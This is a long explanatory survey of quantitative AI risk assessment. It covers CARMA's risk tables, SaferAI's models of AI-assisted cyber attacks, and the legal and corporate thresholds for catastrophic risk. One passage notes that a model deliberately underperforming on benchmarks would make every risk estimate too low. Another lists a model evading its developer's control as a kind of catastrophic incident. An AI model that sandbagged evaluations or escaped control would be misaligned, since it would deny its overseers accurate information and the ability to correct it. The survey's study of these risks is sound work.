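| Straight flush in the first five cards | 5 | About 1 in 65,000 | 4 |
| Four of a kind in the first five cards | 4 | About 1 in 4,200 | 5 |

The two poker hands appear to be swapped, and the dice example is off by two levels. An assessor who judges a severity level 4 disaster about as likely as rolling three double sixes would give it risk level 6, but the odds of that roll correspond to risk level 4.

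The likelihood scale also has a gap, because level 1 stops at 1 in 100 million and level 0 begins at 1 in a trillion. CARMA's examples for level 1 include winning a major lottery jackpot with one ticket. The odds for the UK's Lotto, about 1 in 45 million, fit level 1, but those for the US Powerball, about 1 in 292 million, fall into the gap. Whether an assessor rounds such odds up or down matters most for the worst harms. For a 1 in a billion chance of 500 million deaths, rounding up to likelihood level 1 gives risk level 6, while rounding down gives 0.

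The damage figure for severity level 4 also looks like an error. At $10 million per death, 40,000 deaths should correspond to $400 billion, but the paper gives $40 billion. Hurricane Katrina caused about $125 billion in damage, and CARMA lists it as an example of level 3, which would be wrong if level 4 began at $40 billion. One of the workbook's sample scenarios for level 4 has losses of $500 billion, which also fits the larger figure. An assessor who relies on the printed threshold will rate any loss between $40 billion and $400 billion one severity level too high.

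These errors are easy to correct, and an assessor who works from the stated odds can ignore the examples for likelihood. The errors are more misleading for someone who uses the examples as intended, to turn a vague sense of likelihood into a number. Comparing estimates within a team would not reveal the errors, because everyone uses the same tables and would be wrong in the same direction. A reviewer with the log could still find them if the assessors had written down their reasoning. As of August 2025, the planned updates to PRA for AI included more detailed hazards and new tables for judging a system's capabilities and knowledge, but no corrections to the likelihood or severity tables.

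### Admitted limits and record of use

Wisakanto and colleagues do not claim that their risk levels are precise or perfectly reproducible. They accept that people are poor at telling very small probabilities apart, that qualified assessors are scarce, and that nobody can properly validate estimates of events that have never happened. Assessment is hardest when a technical failure spreads through society, because assessors then have to predict how institutions and the public will react. Outsiders may also lack the access they need to assess a commercial model. The framework has no error bars, and the paper lists them as a subject for future research, along with failures that affect several AI systems at once.

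PRA for AI's *Characteristics of Increasingly General-Purpose AI Risk* adds that AI may advance faster than assessors can work, so that some results go out of date quickly, and that a thorough assessment may require more time and expertise than a small organisation has. The shallower protocols require less of both, but they may leave out interactions altogether.

Wisakanto and colleagues argue that rough estimates with stated reasons are better than calling a catastrophe "plausible". This seems right for the log, because a critic can reject the 2% chance of misuse, put in another figure and see what changes, as Lewis's group did with the reactor study's control rods. The argument is weaker for the risk levels, because converting the estimates into levels discards information the assessors have already gathered.

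There is little evidence so far of how the framework works in practice. When the paper appeared, the workbook was in initial user testing, and in November 2025 the project's website still offered the version released a year earlier. CARMA has proposed that the documents describing developers' latest models link to full assessments of them. However, no complete assessment of a real model appears to have been published, so it is unknown whether two competent teams would give the same model similar risk levels. CARMA hopes to study this using logs that assessors agree to share.

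## Nine models of AI-assisted cyber attack

SaferAI, which graded developers' safety frameworks, models fewer threats than the PRA for AI framework covers, but in more detail. It began with cyber attack. Analysts can start from records of attacks that criminals made long before AI could help them, and can measure most of the damage in dollars.

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine models, one for each kind of attack. All nine use the same formula:

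expected damage per year = attackers × attempts per attacker per year × probability that an attempt succeeds × damage per success

AI can raise any of the four factors. If it doubled both the number of attackers and their chance of success, expected damage would quadruple. The method has six steps:

1. Choose the attack scenarios.
2. Break each scenario into factors that an expert can estimate.
3. Estimate every factor for a world without useful AI.
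4. Choose key risk indicators, which here are scores on two hacking benchmarks.
5. Ask experts how each factor would change as the scores rise.
6. Combine the answers in a Monte Carlo simulation.

### From 560 combinations to nine scenarios

The team described each attack by its actor, target and vector (the method of attack). They classified actors on a scale from the research organisation RAND, which runs from OC1 (amateurs) to OC5 (the best-resourced state units). Murray and colleagues count 560 possible combinations in their paper on the method. The team dropped near-duplicates and unrealistic combinations, such as amateurs attacking power grids, and favoured attacks that have been common.

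| Actor | Target | Vector |
|---|---|---|
| OC1, an amateur | Small firms and regional banks | Phishing to redirect invoice payments |
| OC2, one to three criminals | Small organisations with sensitive data | Bought passwords, data theft and extortion |
| OC2, one to three criminals | Small and medium-sized firms | Phishing for logins to sell to other criminals |
| OC3, about ten professionals | Banks, retailers and telecoms firms | Flooding servers with traffic |
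| OC3, about ten professionals | Firms with 75 to 250 employees | Ransomware |
| OC3, about ten professionals | Large firms | Ransomware |
| OC4, a leading state unit | A regional electricity company | Sabotage |
| OC4, a leading state unit | A major electricity company | Sabotage |
| OC5, a top-priority state unit | A large weapons and aerospace contractor | Espionage with malware that rewrites itself |

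The team also kept only scenarios in which they expected AI to help the attackers noticeably. Most of the finished models show AI increasing the damage, but because of this rule, that proportion can't be used to estimate how many kinds of attack AI makes worse. The rules also favour familiar attacks over new ones, such as an AI agent spreading a worm through self-driving cars. Murray and colleagues think novel attacks are a small part of the risk over the next 12 months, but the models can't be used to test this.

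### A ransomware group without AI

Human experts estimated the effect of AI for only one scenario, ransomware against smaller firms. The attackers rent their ransomware from a larger criminal operation. They break in through a known flaw that the firm has not yet fixed, copy its data and encrypt the originals. They then demand about $100,000 for the decryption key and a promise not to publish the copied data, a tactic called double extortion.

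Nobody publishes the number of groups that work this way, so Murray and colleagues estimated it from the size of the whole industry. They assumed that 700 groups and individuals rent ransomware and that about 200 of these are ten-person groups. They then estimated that 40% of the groups pursue firms of this size, 40% of those use double extortion, and 29% of those get in through software flaws, which leaves about ten groups. Other plausible percentages gave a low estimate of one group and a high estimate of 40.

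The team estimated how many attempts each group makes a year in three ways. Staff time would allow about 150, past successes implied 350, and the income needed to keep a group together implied 400. They settled on 200, with a range from 75 to 500.

SaferAI divided the attack itself into steps taken from MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue of hackers' techniques. An attack succeeds only if every step does, so each step's probability assumes that the previous step worked. The last column below shows each step's share of the total difficulty, calculated from the most likely values. SaferAI measures difficulty as the negative logarithm of the probability, so a step that cannot fail has zero difficulty.

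| Step | Most likely probability | Range (5th to 95th percentile) | Share of difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Get into the network | 60% | 25–90% | 13% |
| Run malicious code | 50% | 20–90% | 18% |
| Gain administrator rights | 70% | 25–90% | 9% |
| Map the network | 85% | 70–95% | 4% |
| Move to other machines | 65% | 50–80% | 11% |
| Collect data | 90% | 75–95% | 3% |
| Keep control of the malware | 90% | 80–100% | 3% |
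| Copy the data out | 85% | 70–90% | 4% |
| Encrypt the files | 80% | 60–90% | 6% |
| Get paid | 30% | 15–50% | 30% |

The first nine probabilities multiply to 6.4%, so ten groups making 200 attempts each a year would succeed about 130 times and collect about 40 ransoms, worth about $4 million. This excludes victims' recovery costs, which the team estimated separately. The scenario covers a very small part of ransomware crime. Murray and colleagues cite the analytics firm Chainalysis, which put ransomware payments worldwide at more than $1 billion in 2023. They had to define the scenario this narrowly to be able to estimate it, and for the same reason they do not add the nine models into a total for cyber crime.

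The team's published calculations have weak points. Two of the three calculations of attempts per group use a success rate of about 10%. Using the table's 6.4% instead would give about 550 and 630 attempts a year, both above the top of the team's range. There is also little data behind the individual steps, because attackers do not publish their failures and victims often hide attacks.

One cybersecurity expert reviewed each set of baseline figures. To test whether such reviews catch mistakes, Murray and colleagues secretly falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent to one reviewer, along with the reasons given for them. The reviewer objected to all three. This is encouraging, but the test covered only one reviewer and one of the nine models, and a deliberately false figure may be easier to spot than an honest error.

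### From benchmark scores to attackers' abilities

Nobody can run an experiment to measure how much AI helps real criminals at each step, so the team used two benchmarks as indirect evidence. Cybench consists of 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench of 40 real software flaws for which companies had paid rewards. The team ranked each benchmark's tasks by difficulty and asked experts questions of this form: if this is the hardest task an AI model can reliably solve, and a criminal group has full access to the model, how likely is the group to gain administrator rights?

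The answers let an analyst estimate the risk for any model with a known score. Murray and colleagues focus on three levels: no useful AI, the best AI of late 2025, and a hypothetical AI that has saturated both benchmarks, solving nearly everything in them.

Real models do not solve tasks in order of difficulty. The best BountyBench result available to the team was for an OpenAI model that found five flaws, which the team ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st from easiest to hardest. These ranks add up to 113. The ranks from 1 to 14 add up to 105, and adding 15 would exceed 113, so the team treated the model as able to solve the 14 easiest tasks. It had solved two of those 14, plus three harder ones that the experts were told to assume it could not solve.

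The figures for late-2025 AI also appear to contain an error. The human experts saw only five BountyBench tasks, and the team chose the one they describe as 13th in difficulty to represent the best model. Their table lists that task as 16th, which is too hard under their rule, and the next easier task the experts saw was 3rd. If the table is right, the experts' estimate for late-2025 AI is based on a more capable model than it should be. An error in the other direction may partly offset this, because models newer than the one tested already existed but had no published BountyBench results.

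### Nine experts and fifty questions

The team approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. They followed the IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate), a variant of the Delphi method. Each expert first worked alone and, for every question, gave a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the true value lay within the range. The experts then discussed their reasons in an online workshop led by people with strong forecasting records, and each made a second, final set of estimates alone.

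Each expert had to answer 50 questions twice, one for each of ten factors at five levels of AI ability. SaferAI estimates that one such exercise costs about $10,000 and takes about eight weeks. Nine exercises would cost about $90,000, which is little for a large AI developer, but willing experts are harder to find than the money.

Experts at the workshop discussed the reasons behind the numbers. Some thought AI would bring many new groups into ransomware by removing the need for technical skill. Others replied that the main barriers are money and reputation, since LockBit, once the largest ransomware operation, had asked newcomers for a deposit of one bitcoin. AI could increase the number of attempts by speeding up the slowest technical work, but a group that attacks more often also attracts more police attention. The experts also disagreed about whether an AI that is good at hacking would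 be any better at negotiating a ransom.

The respondents disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of groups or the size of the damage, than about probabilities. One reason is that the technical success rate had a ceiling, while the number of groups and the size of a ransom did not. To save time, the team did not ask about steps that already succeed at least 85% of the time. The table has four such steps, and their success rates multiply to 59%. Even if AI made every other step certain to succeed, the technical success rate could therefore rise from 6.4% to at most 59%, about ninefold.

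Some answers were careless. One expert estimated that AI would cut a factor to a third of its baseline value, apparently because they had overlooked the baseline. Another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability.

To combine the answers, the team fitted a probability distribution to each expert's estimate of each factor. For quantities, the average of the distribution depends on its minimum *a*, its most likely value *m* and its maximum *b*:

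average = (a + 4m + b) / 6

The range matters because the average can differ from the most likely value. The most likely baseline number of groups is 10, but a distribution from 0 to 70 with about 5% of its probability above the team's high estimate of 40 has an average of 18. An analyst who multiplied only the most likely values would miss this difference.

Each run of the Monte Carlo simulation picks one expert at random and draws all its values from that expert's distributions. For both levels of AI ability, the average damage is above the range containing the middle half of the results, so a minority of very high estimates accounts for much of the average. For example, if eight experts expected damage of $10 million and a ninth expected $500 million, the average would be about $64 million, which none of them expected. Readers need to see the whole distribution, and preferably each expert's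 own.

### Language models as estimators

For the other eight scenarios, Murray and colleagues gave the questions to Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, instead of a human panel. They told it to answer as five different experts, including a malware analyst and a former intelligence officer. One human expert checked the answers for implausible values.

The ransomware scenario allowed a direct comparison between the language model and the human experts. The model's probabilities were within 6% of the experts' on average and never more than 15% away, but its estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. Because the formula multiplies the factors, the estimates of total risk differed much more, and the experts' estimate of the increase was in some cases more than ten times the model's.

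The five simulated experts also agreed with each other more than the human experts did. One model given five sets of instructions may produce much the same opinion each time, so this agreement is weak evidence that the experts are right. They also sometimes predicted less risk from an AI that could solve a harder task, even though the instructions said it could solve all the easier ones too.

Murray and colleagues ran several other checks. The language model's answers differed by no more than 3.6 percentage points between the two benchmarks, and they were close to those of one of two human groups in an earlier study. These checks measure consistency and agreement, but none compares an estimate with a real outcome.

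### Where AI adds to the damage

In seven of the nine scenarios, the modelled expected damage is higher with late-2025 AI than without AI. The largest proportional increase is for amateur phishing, because AI can already gather information about victims and write convincing personal emails. The estimates rise further if AI saturates the benchmarks, and in nearly all the models they also become more uncertain.

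The two exceptions, ransomware against large firms and espionage by a top state unit, are hard to believe as stated. The language model's stated rationale was that current AI tools would slow skilled attackers down or mislead them, but attackers can stop using a tool they find unhelpful. Murray and colleagues identify a second cause, which is that the language model often replaced a wide, lopsided baseline range with a narrow, even one. For example, if it raised the most likely number of ransomware groups from 10 to 12 but gave a range of only 5 to 20, the average would fall by a third, from 18 to 12. The same effect could be hiding some of the increase in the other scenarios the language model estimated.

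None of the four factors explains the increase in every model. The number of attempts per attacker is never the largest contributor, and AI does not consistently help weak attackers more than strong ones. The paired scenarios were meant to show whether AI lets attackers move up to larger targets. The ransomware models do not clearly show this. In the models of attacks on electricity companies, more attackers target large companies, but successful attacks on large companies increase less than those on small ones.

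For ransomware against smaller firms, where people supplied the estimates, SaferAI also tracked which steps stop attackers most often. Without AI, gaining administrator rights is a bigger obstacle than moving to other machines. With late-2025 AI the order reverses, because AI helps much more with gaining administrator rights. Once AI saturates the benchmarks, getting into the network also becomes a less important obstacle. A firm that plans its defences around today's obstacles might therefore spend money on a step that AI will soon make easy.

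The baseline order is fragile, however. By the most likely values in the table, moving to other machines is the harder step, with a 65% chance of success against 70% for gaining administrator rights. Gaining administrator rights is harder on average, at about 62% against about 64%, only because its range extends down to 25%. A gap of two percentage points is weak support for a spending decision. The large contribution of administrator rights to the increase in success is a more reliable finding.

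### When a benchmark runs out

The team chose benchmarks on which the best models still scored well below the maximum, because a benchmark that every strong model passes cannot be used to compare them. At the time of the work, in late 2025, the best model solved about 55% of the Cybench tasks it attempted. By mid-2026 the best models scored close to the maximum on Cybench, so it no longer meets the team's condition.

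This affects the estimates in two ways. First, for factors tied to Cybench, the saturated level was supposed to describe a hypothetical future, but it is now the closest match to the present. Second, further progress no longer changes those factors. If next year's model is twice as useful to a criminal, it will still score close to 100%, and the risk estimated from the experts' answers will stay the same because Cybench can't measure the improvement.

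Factors tied to BountyBench can still change as scores rise, and they matter more because the experts' estimates rose more steeply with BountyBench scores than with Cybench scores. An analyst can set the two benchmarks separately in the model, so a partial update is possible. Any further update requires finding a harder benchmark and paying for another round of elicitation. Because benchmarks stay useful for a year or less and each scenario takes eight weeks, the cheaper estimates from language models become more attractive, despite their poor record on quantities.

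Reliance on benchmarks is also a weakness of all nine risk models. If a developer puts too little effort into testing an AI model, or the AI model deliberately underperforms, its scores will be too low, and so will every estimate based on them. Murray and colleagues expect that this source of error could outweigh all the others.

### When two factors rise together

Touzet and colleagues observe that published attempts to quantify AI risk tend to overlook dependencies between events. An example with invented numbers shows how much this can matter. Suppose two futures are equally likely. In one, AI is of little use to criminals, who make 100 attacks a year with a 5% success rate. In the other, AI is very useful to them, and they make 300 attacks a year with a 15% success rate. Each successful attack does $1 million in damage.

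An analyst who treats the two factors as independent multiplies their averages, 200 attacks and 10%, and gets expected damage of $20 million. The correct figure is the average of the two futures:

(100 × 0.05 + 300 × 0.15) / 2 × $1 million = $25 million

The analyst's figure is a fifth too low. If the factors moved in opposite directions, so that criminals made 300 attacks when 5% succeeded and 100 attacks when 15% succeeded, the expected damage would be only $15 million, and the analyst's figure would be a third too high. In general, the average of a product equals the product of the averages plus the covariance, which measures how far two quantities move together:

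E[XY] = E[X] × E[Y] + Cov(X, Y)

The error from assuming independence grows with the number of factors. Suppose each of four factors is equally likely to be 50% above or 50% below its average. If they always move together, expected damage is about 2.6 times what an analyst who assumed independence would calculate. Ignoring the shared cause of failure in the reactor's backup pumps leads to the same kind of error.

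SaferAI's simulation captures some of this. It draws all the factors from one expert at a time, so an expert who expects AI to help with everything contributes high values throughout. If the two futures above were the firm views of two different experts, the simulation would correctly give $25 million. But if one expert thought both futures possible, it would draw that expert's two factors independently and give only $20 million. A function called a copula can link such factors, but the experts would also have to estimate the strength of each link, and SaferAI doubted that their estimates would be good enough to improve the result.

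### Should experts estimate the parts or the total?

In an online exchange with SaferAI's researchers, one critic questioned whether multiplying narrow estimates is worthwhile. A much more lucrative kind of attack would attract many more attempts. Defenders spend more on security after losses, and governments may step in if the damage becomes severe. SaferAI's models leave out these reactions and hold defences constant. An expert asked directly for next year's total damage can take them into account, and the critic expected that estimate to be more accurate.

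The researchers gave several reasons for asking experts narrow questions instead of asking only for a total. They cited the older studies of elicitation, and their own experts had told them that narrow questions are easier to think about. Experts who give only a total may also be imagining different scenarios without anyone noticing. Most importantly, a total does not show where the risk comes from, so defenders cannot use it to decide which step to protect, and developers cannot use it to decide which ability to measure. The researchers conceded that multiplying the narrow answers might introduce enough error to cancel the benefit.

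The critic was not persuaded by the argument that experts agree more easily on narrow questions. If experts agree about every part but still disagree about the total, they must disagree about how the parts combine. The organisers settled that question by choosing the formula, so the result does not reflect the experts' doubts about it.

This objection is strong against the totals but much weaker against the breakdown, which can be useful even if the totals are wrong, as it was in the reactor study. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. But anyone who wants to compare expected damage with a risk threshold needs the total, and the missing reactions could affect it more than an error in any single step.

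With little extra work, SaferAI could ask each expert to estimate the total directly as well as the separate factors. Suppose an expert's separate estimates multiply to $500 million, but the same expert directly estimates a total of $100 million. The expert either believes in something the formula omits, such as a response by defenders, or has made a mistake in one of the answers. A follow-up question would usually reveal which.

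To find out which method is more accurate, researchers would need to compare estimates with outcomes. They could randomly assign experts to estimate either totals or the separate factors, then score both groups against what happened a year later. The experts would have to estimate something observable, such as the number of ransomware payments by firms of a certain size, because nobody can observe how much damage would have occurred without AI. The test would also have to cover many kinds of attack, since either method could get a single one right by luck.

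### Checking the models against real attacks

SaferAI says it has not yet validated its models against incident data. Murray and colleagues propose publishing advance predictions of the results of controlled studies in which some people attack a test system with AI and others without it. The ransomware model also predicts that each group will carry out substantially more double-extortion attacks once AI saturates BountyBench. Murray and colleagues think security companies that track these groups could check this forecast, because the increase should be large enough to see.

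Even a clear change in the number of attacks would be hard to interpret. Ransom payments reached a record in 2023 and then fell by 36% in a year, according to Chainalysis, while AI models were improving quickly. AI may have made no difference, or it may have prevented a larger fall. Criminals also change their methods for reasons unrelated to AI. The Cl0p group used to be known for double extortion and now increasingly steals data without encrypting anything. If other groups do the same, the number of double-extortion attacks could fall even while AI makes attackers more effective.

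## Risk thresholds: how much expected harm is too much

SaferAI's totals for cyber attack can guide a decision only if somebody has set a risk threshold, which is a level of expected harm, or a probability of harm, that a developer must not exceed. Lawmakers in the European Union, California and New York now require the largest developers to address catastrophic or systemic risks, but they have not set such a threshold.

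### What the law asks

The European Union comes closest to requiring a PRA. Its AI Act requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, and a code of practice sets out one way to comply. The code's safety chapter, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, requires signatories to model each systemic risk, starting from written scenarios, and "estimate the probability and severity of harm". The estimate may be a probability distribution, a percentage range paired with a range of damage in euros, or a word such as "moderate", so a developer can comply with verbal ratings like those Anthropic already publishes.

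Developers also decide what is acceptable. For each main risk, they must define and justify measurable tiers, including at least one the model has not reached. They must add a safety margin and proceed only if they judge the risk acceptable. The tiers must describe what a model can do, and may also include risk estimates. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* still counts the duty to estimate risk as a major advance on company practice.

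The code is voluntary, and according to the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*, following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the act. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the act by evaluating models, restricting their market access and fining providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information three weeks later (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

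California and New York fix a severity but no probability. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion of property damage. The incident must also be of a listed kind:

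- The model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- It carries out a cyber attack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

SB 53 sets no numerical threshold for when the chance of such an incident is "material", so a developer cannot tell from the bill whether 1 in 1,000 qualifies. It requires large developers to publish a framework describing how they define and assess their own capability thresholds, but according to an analysis by the California Legislature, it prescribes no particular standards for these disclosures.

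The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has almost the same definition, but adds that a fall in share value does not count as property damage. A large developer faces a penalty of up to $1 million, or up to $3 million for later violations, if it breaks its own framework, but not if it follows a lax one. The governor signed the act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

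Illinois has also enacted a law on advanced models, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Rubio-Licht's *Newsom pitches California AI rules as US template* (2026) reports that Governor Gavin Newsom of California proposed baseline safety standards and mandatory third-party oversight in November 2026. Members of both parties in Congress have drafted a bill that would override state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

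### Three companies, two kinds of threshold

Since the law lets developers set their own risk thresholds, their wording matters. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) compared three leading companies' July 2026 cyber thresholds in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*.

| Company | What triggers the threshold | Type |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, "High" | The model removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets | Capability |
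| OpenAI, "Critical" | The model finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or carries out new kinds of attack when given only a broad goal | Capability |
| Google DeepMind | The model helps enough with high-impact attacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale" | Harm |
| Anthropic | No cyber threshold | None |

A model can cross a capability threshold without crossing a risk threshold, and vice versa. For example, a model that can run whole attacks by itself meets OpenAI's "High" wording, but it adds almost no expected harm if only ten vetted researchers can use it. A weaker model that makes fraud slightly easier for millions of criminals could fall short of "High" and still add a lot of expected harm. Google DeepMind's wording is closer to a risk threshold, but it doesn't quantify "severe".

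Anthropic listed advanced cyber attacks as a danger in an earlier policy but did not set a threshold for them, and it dropped the category in February 2026. Two months later, OpenAI classed GPT-5.5 as "High", added safeguards and set up a restricted-access programme. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview outperformed GPT-5.5 on the same hacking test, but Anthropic's policy had no cyber threshold.

### From $500 billion of cybercrime to a 1.5% target

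Anterola and colleagues tried to put such thresholds on one scale, using SaferAI's six-step method. For each kind of attack, they use a shorter form of SaferAI's formula:

expected harm per year = attempts per year × probability of success × harm per success

Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti (2026) start from the total damage cybercrime does without AI, which they put at about $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Their estimate combines global spending on cybersecurity with surveys of British businesses and American individuals, both scaled up to the world. It leaves out stolen intellectual property and damaged reputations. Victims reported $16.6 billion of losses to the FBI in 2024, which Anterola and colleagues treat as a lower bound.

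They divide the $500 billion among ten kinds of attack. Phishing for passwords, for example, gets 80 million attempts a year, a 10% success rate and $10,000 of harm per success, or $80 billion. They then assume that public access to a model as capable as Mythos Preview adds 20% more attempts, and that 12% of these succeed:

0.20 × 80 million × 0.12 × $10,000 = $19.2 billion

Adding up all ten kinds by tier of attacker gives the following totals:

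| Tier of attacker | Crimes | Annual harm without AI | Harm AI adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (low-skilled) | Phishing, common malware | $120 billion | $26.4 billion |
| 2 | Email fraud, ransomware against smaller firms | $140 billion | $23.3 billion |
| 3 | Ransomware and data theft at large firms | $150 billion | $18 billion |
| 4 | Attacks through unknown flaws or through suppliers | $60 billion | $0.24 billion |
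| 5 (state-level) | Sabotage of infrastructure, national-scale attacks | $30 billion | $0.01 billion |
| Total | | $500 billion | $67.9 billion |

The last step is to multiply the added harm by a number that depends on how the developer releases the model. This multiplier is 1 for public access. For vetted access, it rises from attacker tier 1 to tier 5, because a state unit can pose as a legitimate customer more easily than an amateur can. For access with safety filters, it falls slightly from tier 1 to tier 5.

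| Release | Multiplier | Added harm per year |
|---|---|---|
| Open weights, which anyone can download and modify | 2 | $135.8 billion |
| Public access | 1 | $67.9 billion |
| Public access with safety filters | 0.45 to 0.60 | $39.3 billion |
| Vetted customers only | 0.001 to 0.09 | $0.32 billion |
| Internal use only | About 0 | Under $0.01 billion |

Anterola and colleagues set the limit at $1 billion a year, a figure taken from SB 53. To stay below it, safeguards would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of what public access allows. That percentage is the $1 billion limit divided by the estimated added harm of about $67 billion a year, so any doubt about the estimate applies equally to the 1.5% target.

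Both figures move with the estimate of cybercrime:

| Annual cybercrime without AI | Added harm with public access | Exposure allowed under a $1 billion limit |
|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | $13.6 billion | 7.4% |
| $500 billion | $67.9 billion | 1.5% |
| $1 trillion | $135.8 billion | 0.74% |

The added harm from public access exceeds the $1 billion limit in every row. Even if total cybercrime were only the $16.6 billion that victims reported to the FBI, the added harm would be about $2.3 billion. The limit is very strict relative to total cybercrime. If that total is $500 billion, any model that raised it by more than 0.2% would exceed the limit. Nobody could detect such a small rise in a total known only to within a factor of ten, so a regulator could not use crime statistics to show that a developer had exceeded the limit.

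### How much of the calculation is evidence

Anterola and colleagues took only two main inputs from outside sources, the total for cybercrime and the success rate in a hacking test, which they use for tier 3. They chose the rest themselves and say so. They picked the amounts for ten kinds of attack to add up to $500 billion, so the large share for low-skilled crime is an assumption. They also chose the number of extra attempts, most of the success rates and all the release multipliers, and they did not run a Monte Carlo simulation to show the combined uncertainty.

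Some of these choices make the total too low, because the calculation counts only the extra attempts that AI makes possible and assumes that criminals who were already active gain nothing. If attackers in the lowest three tiers also achieved the higher success rates in their existing attempts, the added harm would be about $164 billion. The calculation also leaves out AI's help to defenders, which makes the total too high. Defenders may benefit most in the first two tiers, where 73% of the added harm arises. If better defences cancelled all the added harm in those tiers, about $18 billion would remain.

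Neither change alters the conclusion about public access, but the conclusion about vetted access depends heavily on how well vetting works. Anterola and colleagues assume that vetting removes all but 0.9% of the exposure from tier 3. If tier 3 attackers kept 5%, for example by using front companies or stolen accounts, added harm would rise from $0.32 billion to just over $1 billion. Developers would need to measure how often impostors pass their checks. Anterola and colleagues rightly call the 1.5% a target for auditors, since no company has shown that it can meet that figure.

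### Two successes in ten trials

The hacking test uses a cyber range, a simulated corporate network in which a model must complete a 32-step attack. Each trial is limited to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text a model reads and writes. The last column gives 95% confidence intervals for the true success rates.

| Model | Average steps completed | Full attacks | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | 0 of 10 | 0% to 31% |
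| GPT-5.5 | 22 | 2 of 10 | 3% to 56% |
| Mythos Preview | 22 | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |

Two successes in ten could come from a model that nearly always fails or from one that succeeds more than half the time. The intervals for GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview overlap, and Mythos Preview succeeded only three times in ten in an earlier evaluation. Success rates also keep rising with the token budget, so a threshold has to specify both the budget and the score.

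Anterola and colleagues propose that a model should trigger extra safeguards when the lower end of its interval is above zero, so that a single lucky run does not trigger them. But the lower end of this kind of interval is above zero whenever a model succeeds at least once. One success in ten trials, for example, gives an interval of 0.3% to 45%. Requiring a lower end above, say, 5% would solve this problem, but GPT-5.5 would then pass, and someone would have to justify the 5%. Ten trials can also miss a capable model, since a model with a true success rate of 10% would fail all ten about 35% of the time.

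It is also unclear what the range measures. Anterola and colleagues use the 60% success rate of Mythos Preview as the probability that a real AI-assisted attack on a large firm succeeds. When they instead multiply the probabilities of the separate steps, most of them from SaferAI's ransomware model, they get 8.4%. They acknowledge this sevenfold gap but do not resolve it. With the lower figure, total added harm would fall to about $52 billion.

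### A yearly total is not a single incident

The $1 billion threshold in SB 53 applies to damage from a single incident, but Anterola and colleagues compare it with the expected harm from millions of attacks over a year. They use it as a rough reference point and do not claim that a model above it would violate the law. The two measures can give opposite results. A model that adds $67.9 billion in expected harm a year through small frauds may never cause an incident that meets the law's definition of catastrophic. A model with a 1 in 100 chance each year of causing a $20 billion disaster adds only $200 million in expected harm a year, well below $1 billion.

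Their figures can also give a rough answer to the question SB 53 raises. Only the two kinds of attack in tier 5 do more than $1 billion of harm per success on average. With public access, AI adds this many successful ones per year:

(0.02 × 60 × 0.002) + (0.02 × 12 × 0.001) = 0.00264

At this rate, AI would add one attack with losses above $1 billion about every 380 years. The estimate is sensitive to how widely losses vary around the average. AI also adds 0.35 successful attacks a year through suppliers, with an average loss of $500 million each. If one in ten of those exceeded $1 billion, the combined rate would rise to about one every 27 years. Both rates include too many attacks, because SB 53 covers cyber attacks only when the model acts without meaningful human oversight. A legislature that wanted to set a risk threshold would have to decide whether one such incident every 380 years,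 or every 27, is acceptable.

### Why biology has no number

The same formula applies to biological attacks, with casualties in place of dollars, but Anterola and colleagues decline to put numbers into it. Analysts can use records of past cybercrime to correct a bad estimate, but sophisticated biological attacks have been so rare in modern times that nobody can observe how often people attempt them, how often the attempts succeed or how many people they would kill. Experts can still estimate each of these, but they have no outcomes to check their estimates against.

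Models already score close to the maximum on some tests of written knowledge, but few tests cover the later, physical stages of an attack. An attacker has to get through every stage, so better knowledge may barely raise the overall chance of success if laboratory work remains the obstacle. If an attacker can get through a stage by any of several routes, however, that stage works like an OR gate, and an analyst who considers only one route will underestimate the risk.

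Anthropic came closest to testing the whole process in trials where people planned with and without a model's help. Help from Claude Opus 4 multiplied their scores by 1.82, and help from Opus 4.5 by 1.97, just short of the doubling that Anthropic had chosen in advance as a signal. Its next model seemed slightly less helpful. The samples were small and the results have no error ranges, so both the rise and the fall could be noise. It is better to leave the number blank here, following the advice Lewis's group gave about reactors.

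For AI that automates AI research, Anterola and colleagues set a numerical threshold based on the speed of progress, without estimating the harm that progress might cause. A company would cross the threshold if its models improved at five times the past trend for at least three months. By their calculation, Mythos Preview reached 2.7 times the trend.

### How aviation arrived at one in a billion

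Regulators of large passenger aircraft do have a numerical limit. Under European and US guidance, any failure that would be catastrophic should occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. They derived the figure from the accident record. Serious accidents had happened about once in a million flight hours, and about a tenth of them came from failures of the aircraft's systems. Regulators assumed that an aircraft has about 100 possible catastrophic failures and shared the allowance equally among them:

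1/1,000,000 × 1/10 × 1/100 = 1/1,000,000,000

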